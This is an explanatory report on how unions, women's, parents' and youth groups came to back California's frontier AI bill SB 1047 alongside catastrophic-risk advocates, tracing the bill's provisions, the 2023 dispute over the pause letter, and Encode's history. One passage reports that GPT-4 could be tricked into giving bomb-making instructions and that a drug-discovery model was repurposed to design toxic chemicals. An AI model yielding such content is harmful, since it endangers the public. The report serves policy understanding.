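# Alliances between present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates on frontier AI bills

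## What is a frontier AI bill, and why were present-harm advocates expected to oppose it?

A frontier AI bill requires developers of frontier models to take steps to prevent catastrophic risks or to disclose them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and legislators usually define them by the computing power used to train them or the money spent on training. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

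Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have taken up bills of this kind. Some of the support has unexpectedly come from labor unions, youth groups, parents' groups, and women's and civil-rights organizations. These groups mostly work on present harms, meaning already documented harms from AI such as discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, job loss and injury to children. Other organizations work mainly on catastrophic risk, including human extinction. In 2023, prominent researchers of present harms publicly accused these catastrophic-risk advocates, in strong terms, of distracting people from real injuries. Applied to legislation, their complaint is the present-harms-first objection, which is that a frontier AI bill is misdirected because lawmakers should deal with present harms before speculative ones.

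### What SB 1047 required

The two sides first had to decide whether to work together on SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. Legislators amended it heavily, so news accounts from different months describe rather different versions. The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

SB 1047 applied to very few companies. A model was a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Both conditions were required, although The Markup, in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, described them as alternatives. A company that trained an existing covered model further (fine-tuning) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on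 the extra training. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold amount of computing power, so no model known at the time met the definition.

The harms also had to be large. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. On any natural reading, the definition also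 did not cover a biased hiring tool, a fake nude of a classmate or a round of layoffs, even if the software behind it ran on a covered model.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly and fully, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. Before release, it had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves). The shutdown duty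 covered only models under the developer's control. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a summary for the Carnegie Endowment, traces limits of this kind to the worries of open-source developers, who publish their weights and cannot recall copies others have downloaded.

The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, a court order and civil penalties. Civil penalties could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. They applied only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers had to take "reasonable care", and a court could consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful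 models.

The whistleblower section was probably the part of the bill most familiar to unions. It protected employees from retaliation for going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the safety rules, or that any model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's protection applied even if nobody had broken a law, whereas existing law, The Markup explained, mainly protected people who reported violations. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The same article recounts how the section grew. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for such protection, and Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign nondisparagement agreements or forfeit stock options. The Assembly privacy committee then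 recommended stronger language.

SB 1047 also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. A 14-member consortium would plan it, with members drawn from a list that included universities, technical experts, ethicists, consumer advocates and "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium would have to consider how CalCompute could use the state's existing public workforce. These provisions would take effect only if a state budget funded them. The bill reserved no seats for labor or civil-rights groups on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the regulations on thresholds and audits. It did reserve seats for the open-source community, the industry, academics and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity.

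Unlike SB 1047, AB 2602 regulates one use of AI. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 at the headquarters of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of that performer. The law firm Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers* quotes the definition, under which a digital replica is a highly realistic, computer-generated version of an identifiable person's voice or likeness, in a performance that the person never gave or that someone has materially altered. AB 2602 protects identifiable people from a specific act and provides a remedy through their contracts, whatever the size of the model. SB 1047 covered the building and release of models, and was meant to protect the public at large from injuries that had not yet happened to anyone. An actors' union would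 probably ask for a bill like AB 2602 first.

### From sponsor to governor

Anyone can propose a bill in California, but they have to persuade a legislator to introduce it, according to *The Legislative Process*, the State Senate's guide for citizens. That legislator is the bill's author. The bill's sponsor is the outside party that formally promotes it and often helps draft it. A sponsor can be an individual, a group or a government agency, according to the City of Cupertino. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and the youth organization Encode Justice.

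The house's Rules Committee assigns the bill to a policy committee by subject, and a committee consultant writes an analysis before the hearing. The analysis typically ends with a list of the organizations that have registered support or opposition with the committee. Registering takes little more than a letter, so a listing is good evidence of an organization's position but weak evidence that it worked for or against the bill. A sponsor, by contrast, has taken on the work of getting the bill passed.

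After testimony the committee votes, and it can amend the bill or defeat it. A bill that costs the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee. Housing California's *Lifecycle of a Bill* notes that this committee can ask for amendments or hold the bill on its "suspense file". On the floor an ordinary bill needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate or 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The other house then repeats the procedure, and if it changes the text, the first house has to agree. The governor can sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

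SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in under eight months. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly privacy committee took it up on June 18. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to the tallies in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

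To describe the risks, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a long passage from an earlier analysis by the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Senate staff had set out the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes protections against algorithmic discrimination, and the principles of TechEquity, an organization concerned with who gains from technology. But they called the need for regulation "especially urgent" for existential risks, citing two public statements from 2023. Many researchers of AI's social harms saw those statements as close to a provocation.

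### The quarrel of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprinted the text. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols with independent experts, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They named some familiar dangers, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs. They also warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and of the loss of control of civilization.

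The signatories cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On March 31 the four replied in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute on the social effects of AI. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", they wrote. They attributed the letter to longtermism, roughly the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and said that this ideology ignores the actual harms of systems already in use. They said the letter left out three such harms: the exploitation of workers together with mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

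They also said what companies should have to do instead: disclose when media are synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and be accountable for their products' outputs. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering the outputs of generative systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. This list closely resembles the membership of the unions and rights groups that legislators would later hear from on frontier AI bills. Anyone who used the statement to predict such groups' positions had reason to expect them to oppose SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to publish safety protocols, but not to disclose training data, and it would have given them no obligations specific to artists or gig workers.

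Mitchell went further in an interview for Reuters's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter's priorities and narrative benefit supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk had signed the letter, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

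On May 30, catastrophic-risk advocates at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The short statement also left out anything the signatories might have disagreed about, including what a government should do.

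The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged present harms. In it, the center called it crucial to address the harms that people were already feeling, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with immediate risks like misinformation while also confronting the risk to human existence. But the "historic coalition" that the center announced consisted of AI experts, philosophers, lawyers, economists and scientists of several kinds, with no unions or civil-rights organizations. The names near the top of the list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the companies that the critics wanted to hold to account.

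The four critics endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, and they shared the signatories' view that decisions about AI should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". That agreement was not enough to bring the two sides together in 2023. The critics wanted their own constituencies to take part in the decisions, and they regarded the talk of powerful digital minds as part of the companies' advertising.

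### Three versions of the objection

The present-harms-first objection combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and a coalition may answer only one of them. If a nurses' union endorses a frontier AI bill, that is evidence about whether catastrophic risks and present harms compete for support, but not about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The attention version holds that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. This is the main point of DAIR's statement, and another researcher whose work the pause letter cited also complained to the press that less-than-existential risks do not get "Hollywood-level attention". The argument assumes that committees have only so many hearing days, reporters only so many stories and foundations only so much money. If it is right, bills on present harms should lose hearings, coverage or votes when a frontier AI bill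 is on the agenda, and present-harm advocates who join a frontier campaign should have less staff time for their own bills. If present-harm bills do as well or better in those sessions, that would be evidence against the claim, and alarm about extinction may even make legislators more willing to regulate AI of every kind. Simple counts will not settle the question. The law firm Pillsbury counted 38 AI bills that California's legislators sent Newsom in the year of SB 1047, on subjects from deepfake nudes to election tampering, but no one knows how many would have reached him without SB 1047.

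The evidence version is that law should follow demonstrated harm. One can hold this view without suspecting anyone's motives or worrying about press coverage. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California made this argument against SB 1047, criticizing its focus on "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". The argument would be stronger if careful tests kept finding that frontier models add little to what a would-be attacker can already do with a search engine, or if experts could not agree on how to measure the danger at all. Tests showing substantial help with a weapon or a cyberattack would weaken it, as would an actual incident. In June 2024 the evidence was thin, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged. Its staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and said that models at the 10^26 threshold might be completely harmless.

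They supported the bill anyway. In the passage they reprinted, the Senate staff had given the reason by quoting the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It argued that models improve and spread faster than legislatures act, so a law that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. People who make this argument accept that the harm is undemonstrated but reject demonstration as the right test. Evidence about models can narrow the disagreement, but part of it is about how much proof a legislature should want before it acts against a very large loss, which no experiment will settle.

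Mitchell's remark about who benefits points to the capture version, in which talk of catastrophe serves the companies. Warnings that a product could end civilization also advertise its power. They can shift blame from the builder to the machine, which is what the four critics meant when they wrote that such language "misattributes agency". They may also steer legislators toward remote dangers and away from costly rules on data, labor and liability, or toward rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Evidence that AI companies drafted or financed frontier AI bills, or backed them as a substitute for rules on present harms, would support this version.

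Strong opposition from the same companies would count against the charge of capture, and SB 1047 met plenty of it. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article sympathetic to the bill, reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it after years in which industry leaders had said they wanted regulation. A company could still benefit from such talk while fighting the law, so opposition to a bill refutes only the claim that the bill itself was the companies' project. Anthropic is a harder case because it asked for changes, got some of them and then, as Kohler reports, gave the amended bill measured support. Whether that was capture depends on what the changes removed and whether the groups that had already endorsed SB 1047 would have wanted to keep it.

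## Who joined the campaign for California's SB 1047, and what reasons did they give?

The best-known present-harm advocates who supported SB 1047 did so after the Legislature had passed it. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW), the women's political committee Fund Her and the parents' group ParentsTogether Action all wrote to Governor Newsom in September 2024, when he had yet to decide whether to sign the bill but nobody could change its text. A smaller group of allies had joined months earlier, including two of the three sponsors, a council of ironworkers, the service workers' union SEIU and a Latino foundation. Only these early supporters could have affected what the bill required.

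| First dated record of support | Organization | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (sponsor) | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
| April 2 | Encode Justice (sponsor) | Youth organization |
| April 2 | Economic Security California Action (sponsor) | Economic-policy campaign group |
| April 2 | District Council of Iron Workers | Union |
| June 18 | SEIU California | Union |
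| June 18 | Latino Community Foundation | Foundation |
| Early July | Consumer Watchdog | Consumer group |
| *August 28–29* | *The Legislature passes the bill* | |
| September 11 | SAG-AFTRA | Performers' union |
| September 11 | NOW | Women's-rights organization |
| September 11 | Fund Her | Political action committee |
| September 17 | ParentsTogether Action | Parents' group |
| September 19 | NAVA | Voice actors' association |
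| September 24 | More than 125 artists | Individual signatories |
| September 29 (may have joined earlier) | United Food and Commercial Workers; California Federation of Labor Unions | Union; statewide union federation |

### The sponsors

Only one of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, came from the catastrophic-risk side. It is the political arm of the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Encode Justice began by campaigning against algorithmic bias, and Economic Security California Action belongs to a national network best known for promoting a guaranteed income. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also sought broad support from the start. His February 2024 announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, presented CalCompute, a planned public computing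 cluster, as a way for startups, researchers and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems.

The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on June 18 and allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes apiece (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Wiener brought witnesses from Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. A lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, like other supporters, gave only her name and her client's at the microphone.

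Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, spoke mostly about power. She told the committee that a handful of AI companies were shaping her generation's future "without our knowledge or consent", while consumers and the public bore the risks. The four critics of the pause letter had made a related complaint in 2023, asking that people affected by AI have a say in it. Revanur did not mention discrimination, deepfakes or jobs.

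Ari Kagan, a startup founder who spoke for Economic Security California Action, said the bill dealt with "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as the loss of the state's electric grid or another pandemic. Existing models did not pose these risks, he said, but the next generation might, and the state should not wait for an AI Chernobyl. Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar precautions in Seoul a month before, but he argued that voluntary promises put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage, so the law should bind all of them. Neither witness claimed that the bill would address the harms their organizations had worked on before.

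### Support before the final votes

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the April 2 hearing, lists 41 supporters, including the sponsors. Most were AI safety research groups, student groups, startups and investment firms. The staff wrote in their summary that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, but the list includes only one union, the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity.

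By June 18 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted 39 supporters. Two of the three new names had a constituency outside technology: SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and the Latino Community Foundation. (The third was Chapman University.)

The ironworkers were missing from the June list, and so was the Future of Life Institute, which had been on the April list. Neither appears to have withdrawn its support. A representative of the institute spoke for the bill at that day's hearing, and the sponsors still counted the ironworkers among their supporters in September. Each committee probably lists only the letters it received, so being listed is better evidence of a group's position than being left off.

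SEIU's reasons for supporting the bill are harder to establish. At the hearing, its representative, Kimberly Rosenberger, gave only her name and position, which was all the chair had invited from anyone but the main witnesses. The Assembly staff analysis quoted three letters of support, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and a coalition of labs and startups that included The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, but nothing from SEIU or the Latino Community Foundation.

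One later change in the bill does fit labor's interests. The June version called for the consultants planning CalCompute to include people from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector. The final version added labor organizations for affected workers to the list of possible members of the planning consortium. The change came after SEIU had registered its support, so the union may have asked for it, or someone in the Capitol may have wanted to keep unions interested.

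The Future of Life Institute's letter to the Senate committee is a clearer example of what an early supporter could ask for. The institute argued in April that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and recommended audits by the state or independent third parties. Senate staff took up the suggestion in their comments. In June the Assembly committee made third-party audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text changed the date to 2026. The institute had asked for audits while legislators were still drafting the bill, though it was surely not the only one to think of them.

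Two civil liberties and privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Oakland Privacy, registered as "support if amended", meaning they would back the bill if its author changed it. EFF's representative announced this position at the hearing while standing in a line of opponents. The sponsors did not include either group in their final list of supporters.

Consumer Watchdog, a California consumer group, had sent a letter of support by early July, when SB 1047 cleared its last policy committee. In the group's article *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, Justin Kloczko pointed out that AI developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required. "This bill is calling their bluff," he wrote. The article also covered bills on children's data, election deepfakes and driverless trucks, as well as AB 2930, which would have made companies assess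 automated decision tools for discrimination.

Kloczko was less enthusiastic about AB 2930, the discrimination bill. He wrote that technology companies appeared to have had input into it, including Workday, a maker of personnel software that had circulated a model bill among legislators in several states. In the press release introducing AB 2930, a Workday lobbyist had said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Legislators had since removed one of the phrases that Kloczko thought would let companies escape the law. Kloczko, a consumer advocate, thus saw companies' influence in California's discrimination bill that summer, whereas the capture version of the present-harms-first objection holds that frontier bills are the ones companies like.

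Among the labor supporters, the joining dates of the last two, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions, are the hardest to establish. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a September 29 press release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists both as supporters alongside SEIU, SAG-AFTRA and the ironworkers. It gives no joining dates. Neither was on the April or June list, so each could have joined over the summer, in time for the floor votes, or in September.

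The sponsors defined their "broad bipartisan coalition" loosely, listing the California Legislature and 77 percent of the state's voters in the same sentence as the unions. A union's name in that sentence is decent evidence that the union backed the bill, but not evidence of whether it campaigned for it.

### The letters to Newsom

The Legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom on September 9, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. Two days later, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* made public three letters to him, from SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her. There was some reason to think late letters might work, since Newsom told the Los Angeles Times (*Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024) that with a bill of this kind "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

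SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, described the tests that SB 1047 would require developers to run against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. The union then wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing deepfake pornography made without its members' consent and the theft of their likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step" and said policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public".

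SB 1047 would have done nothing about either harm, and the union had other bills for those problems. The letter's mention of deepfakes is better read as testimony about the industry. Performers had seen what happens when companies release powerful tools with few precautions, and they did not trust the same companies with more powerful ones. This is a reasonable inference about corporate behavior, but it helps much less in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since an actors' union has no special knowledge of that question.

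The endorsement was unusual for SAG-AFTRA. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that was not directly related to its own industry. The union's legislation tracker for the year listed 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. On August 7, three weeks before the Assembly passed SB 1047, members of its Los Angeles policy committee went to Sacramento for a hearing on AI and workers (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). The Verge's reporter was at first unsure how hard the union would fight for SB 1047, but by late September its president, chief negotiator, secretary-treasurer and a dozen members of its national board had signed a second letter to Newsom in their own names.

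The National Organization for Women (NOW) has around 500,000 members, and The Verge described it as the largest feminist organization in the United States. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She told The Verge that NOW got involved because it worried about what unregulated AI could do to women. She and NOW had earlier supported efforts to ban nonconsensual deepfakes, and she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account. NOW later posted a news item on its site about its letter and the artists' campaign, titled *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

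Nunes's claim about women is plausible for many kinds of disaster, since people with less money and power usually have less to fall back on. It is hardly disputed for deepfakes. But SB 1047 covered disasters, which had not happened, so her claim was about how a future harm would be distributed and was not evidence that the harm would occur. It did give a women's organization a reason to care about a bill that does not mention women.

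She also reminded Newsom of his record on reproductive rights, equal pay and paid family leave, and said it was one reason women had voted for him "time and time again". Newsom had a national political future to consider, and several of the September letters contain a similar passage about who would be grateful to him if he signed the bill.

Fund Her, a political action committee, helped elect 12 progressive women to prominent positions in California in 2022. Of the three letters, Fund Her's came closest to the language of catastrophic-risk advocates. It described a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI", after which "it will be too late to impose safety guardrails". Many researchers of present harms had dismissed this fear of losing control of a machine as fantasy the year before. The group's founder, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge by email that people should listen to the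 experts rather than to executives "skimping on AI safety", and she cited the damage social media had done to children.

The two women's groups, NOW and Fund Her, relied on grave warnings from people at the forefront of AI, whereas SAG-AFTRA had argued from experience. The letters are right if those warnings are right, but neither group had checked them independently or claimed to. Treating their letters as additional evidence of catastrophic risk would therefore count the same experts twice.

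ParentsTogether Action (2024) wrote to Newsom on September 17. Its executive director, Ailen Arreaza, said the group represented more than three million families across the country. Addressing Newsom as a fellow parent, she wrote that parents were always catching up with threats to their children, from social media to gun violence, and that this was a chance to "get out ahead of an emerging threat". She warned of "large-scale risks to society" but cited no case in which AI had already harmed a child. She listed three benefits: safety testing with responsibility for taking precautions, protection for whistleblowers, and leadership on safety and innovation together with public investment in AI infrastructure.

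Her account of SB 1047 is the most accurate of the September letters, in that she promised parents nothing that was not in the bill. She wrote more about CalCompute than the others did, describing it as an investment that would make AI research benefit everyone and "not just commercial interests". She also answered the objection that AI was a matter for Congress, writing that families had learned on privacy and guns that Congress could not or would not act.

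On September 19, Tim Friedlander, president of the voice actors' association NAVA, wrote to Newsom with Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organization. They asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April summary, AB 2013 would require AI developers to publish documentation about the data used to train their systems.

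Pairing the two bills filled a gap in SB 1047, which did not require the training-data documentation that the four critics of the pause letter had wanted. Friedlander and Ayrapetyan presented the bills as complementary, one providing transparency and the other safe development, and said that both resulted from negotiation and compromise. They wrote about fundamental rights, the public's falling trust in AI and the industry's failure to regulate itself, and they praised Newsom for having just signed a law against election deepfakes. They did not mention that people who sell their voices have an obvious interest in learning what recordings went into a system that can imitate them.

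Of the September letters, this one comes closest to answering, in practice, the objection that the two causes compete for attention, because it asks for both a law on training data and a law on catastrophes. It does not prove that the causes never compete, since both bills were already on Newsom's desk, and asking for a second signature takes far less work than getting a second bill through the Legislature.

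### The artists' letter

On September 24, a week after Newsom had signed two laws on digital replicas, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published a letter asking him to sign SB 1047. They included Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Mark Hamill. They thanked him for the replica laws, which would protect artists, but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", as quoted by The Verge. They acknowledged that grave threats from AI had once been science fiction. They based their claim that this had changed on a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned that powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

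Some signatories also gave their own reasons. Mark Ruffalo told the Los Angeles Times that it was sensible to have basic guardrails "instead of waiting for harm to be done", which answers the objection that regulation should wait for evidence of harm. Sean Astin, a member of the union's national board, wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 was still necessary because no other bill would regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them. His colleague Jason Winston George called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" and compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google to speak about the risks, with the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

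The comedian Adam Conover backed SB 1047 without believing in the catastrophic scenario that had moved many of its supporters. In a video, he called himself a big critic of AI and said that much of the talk about a "robot uprising" was "fluff and BS and marketing". But he added that the billionaires who run the industry "really are causing real risks they are not doing enough to prevent". He accepted a good part of what the researchers of present harms had said in 2023, including the charge that talk of doom helps to sell the product. Conover did not spell out how this fit with supporting the bill, but his position makes sense on reasoning such as this: a duty to test the models does the public little harm if the companies exaggerate how powerful they are, and the public needs it if they do not.

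The subheading of Crimmins's Daily Dot article, *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, wrongly described SB 1047, which the artists had endorsed, as a bill that "would further limit deepfakes". The error may have come from the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which opens with a long account of an existing law under which a state official studies deepfakes and doesn't describe what SB 1047 would do until the second paragraph. Some of the public may have misunderstood the bill in the same way, so the artists' popularity is poor evidence of popular support for catastrophic-risk rules.

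The signatories seem to have been better informed. A person in touch with them told The Verge anonymously that many had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections, and that one signatory had written the letter. Some also suspected that Newsom had signed the replica laws with such ceremony so that he could veto SB 1047, "the big one", more quietly. That would mean some performers cared more about the frontier bill than about the replica laws their union had pushed for, though the source was clearly sympathetic to the campaign.

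Meanwhile, the sponsors were recruiting creators and influencers. On a September 2024 page, *Help spread the word!*, they asked them to record short videos supporting SB 1047 and offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on the result. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support before the artists' letter appeared. Campaigns routinely offer such help, and people who use a script can still mean what they say, but dozens of similar videos in the same two weeks do not show that dozens of people reached the same view independently.

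The artists also appealed to Newsom as his supporters, which the unions' registered positions did not do. "We voted for you," they wrote. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and several others had supported him in the 2021 recall election. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after they wrote to him.

### Which of them were civil-rights groups?

Accounts of the coalition often include "social justice" or civil-rights organizations, but the label fits some members better than others. NOW can fairly be called a civil-rights organization because it works for women's legal and economic equality. The Latino Community Foundation serves a community that civil-rights law protects, but it is mainly a funder, and the committee's analysis does not include its reasons for supporting SB 1047. Encode Justice had worked on racial bias in algorithms but was primarily a youth organization,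 and Fund Her works to elect candidates. EFF defends civil liberties, and its support was conditional.

Three large national organizations, the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (an umbrella body for civil rights groups), are not on the April or June list of supporters or on the sponsors' final list. They were not among the opponents in April or June either, almost all of which were trade associations and business groups.

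## How did Encode move from algorithmic bias to sponsoring frontier bills?

Encode, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, worked on present harms for about three years before taking up catastrophic risk in 2023, when it promised to keep working on both. The group has also called itself Encode Justice and Encode AI. Its funding is less well documented than its early campaigns, and in 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to ask who was behind the group.

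### A campaign against bail software

Sneha Revanur launched Encode in July 2020, according to her profile on the group's website (Encode Justice, *Sneha Revanur*). She was 15 (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). She wanted to defeat Proposition 25, a measure on the November 2020 ballot that let California voters decide whether to keep a law ending cash bail, which keeps people in jail before trial if they cannot pay. The Legislature had passed the law in 2018, but the bail industry forced a referendum before it took effect. Under the law, courts would instead have used software to estimate how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again.

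Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, an early profile of the group, recounts how Revanur came across a 2016 investigation of similar software by the news organization ProPublica. The investigation found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Revanur and 15 other teenagers wrote op-eds, organized phone banks and held events against the measure.

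The measure lost, with 56 percent voting no, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use*. The victory was awkward because California kept cash bail, as EFF pointed out, and because Encode had campaigned on the same side as the bail industry, which wanted to stay in business. An article published by the American Bar Association attributes the result to an "unlikely marriage" between that industry and civil rights groups that opposed the software. Encode's first campaign thus already involved a much richer ally with its own motives, the kind of alliance that critics would later find suspicious.

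Revanur told Mic that the vote convinced her the problem went far beyond bail, to health care, employment and voting rights, with "algorithms being used as tools of oppression". Within just over a year the group had 250 members in over 35 states and 25 countries and was campaigning for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition.

The facial recognition campaign probably made Encode's later move to frontier models easier. Encode's complaint about bail software was mostly that it made racially skewed mistakes. With facial recognition, its members also objected that even a perfectly accurate system would let a government track people. Such algorithms, Revanur said, are "dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not." A group that already objects to software that works as intended can easily come to worry about very capable models. That link is an inference,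 and Encode gave other reasons for the move at the time.

### The letter of October 2023

On October 25, 2023, Encode joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter to eight members of Congress, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Seven months earlier, the four critics of the pause letter had accused the same institute of distracting people from real harms. Encode, which by then described itself as a movement of nearly 900 young people, had worked on the kind of harm they meant since its founding.

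The two groups wrote first about algorithmic bias, disinformation and lost jobs, then about larger risks from more powerful systems. They cited early reports that users could trick GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and that researchers could repurpose a drug-discovery system to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. They added that people might lose control of AI altogether if it came to outperform them at most tasks. Encode also argued that its members, because of their age, would have to live with whatever companies were building.

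These examples were rather weak support for the conclusion. Bomb-making instructions from a chatbot may add little to what a determined person can already find, and it is much easier to design a toxic molecule on a computer than to make it. The chemical example also involved a specialized tool, which a law limited to frontier models would not cover. But Encode's decision probably depended less on these reports than on a political claim. The groups wrote that AI governance is "not zero-sum" and that lawmakers should reject "the false choice" between documented present harms and possible future catastrophes. This directly answered the objection that attention to catastrophic risks takes attention away from present harms.

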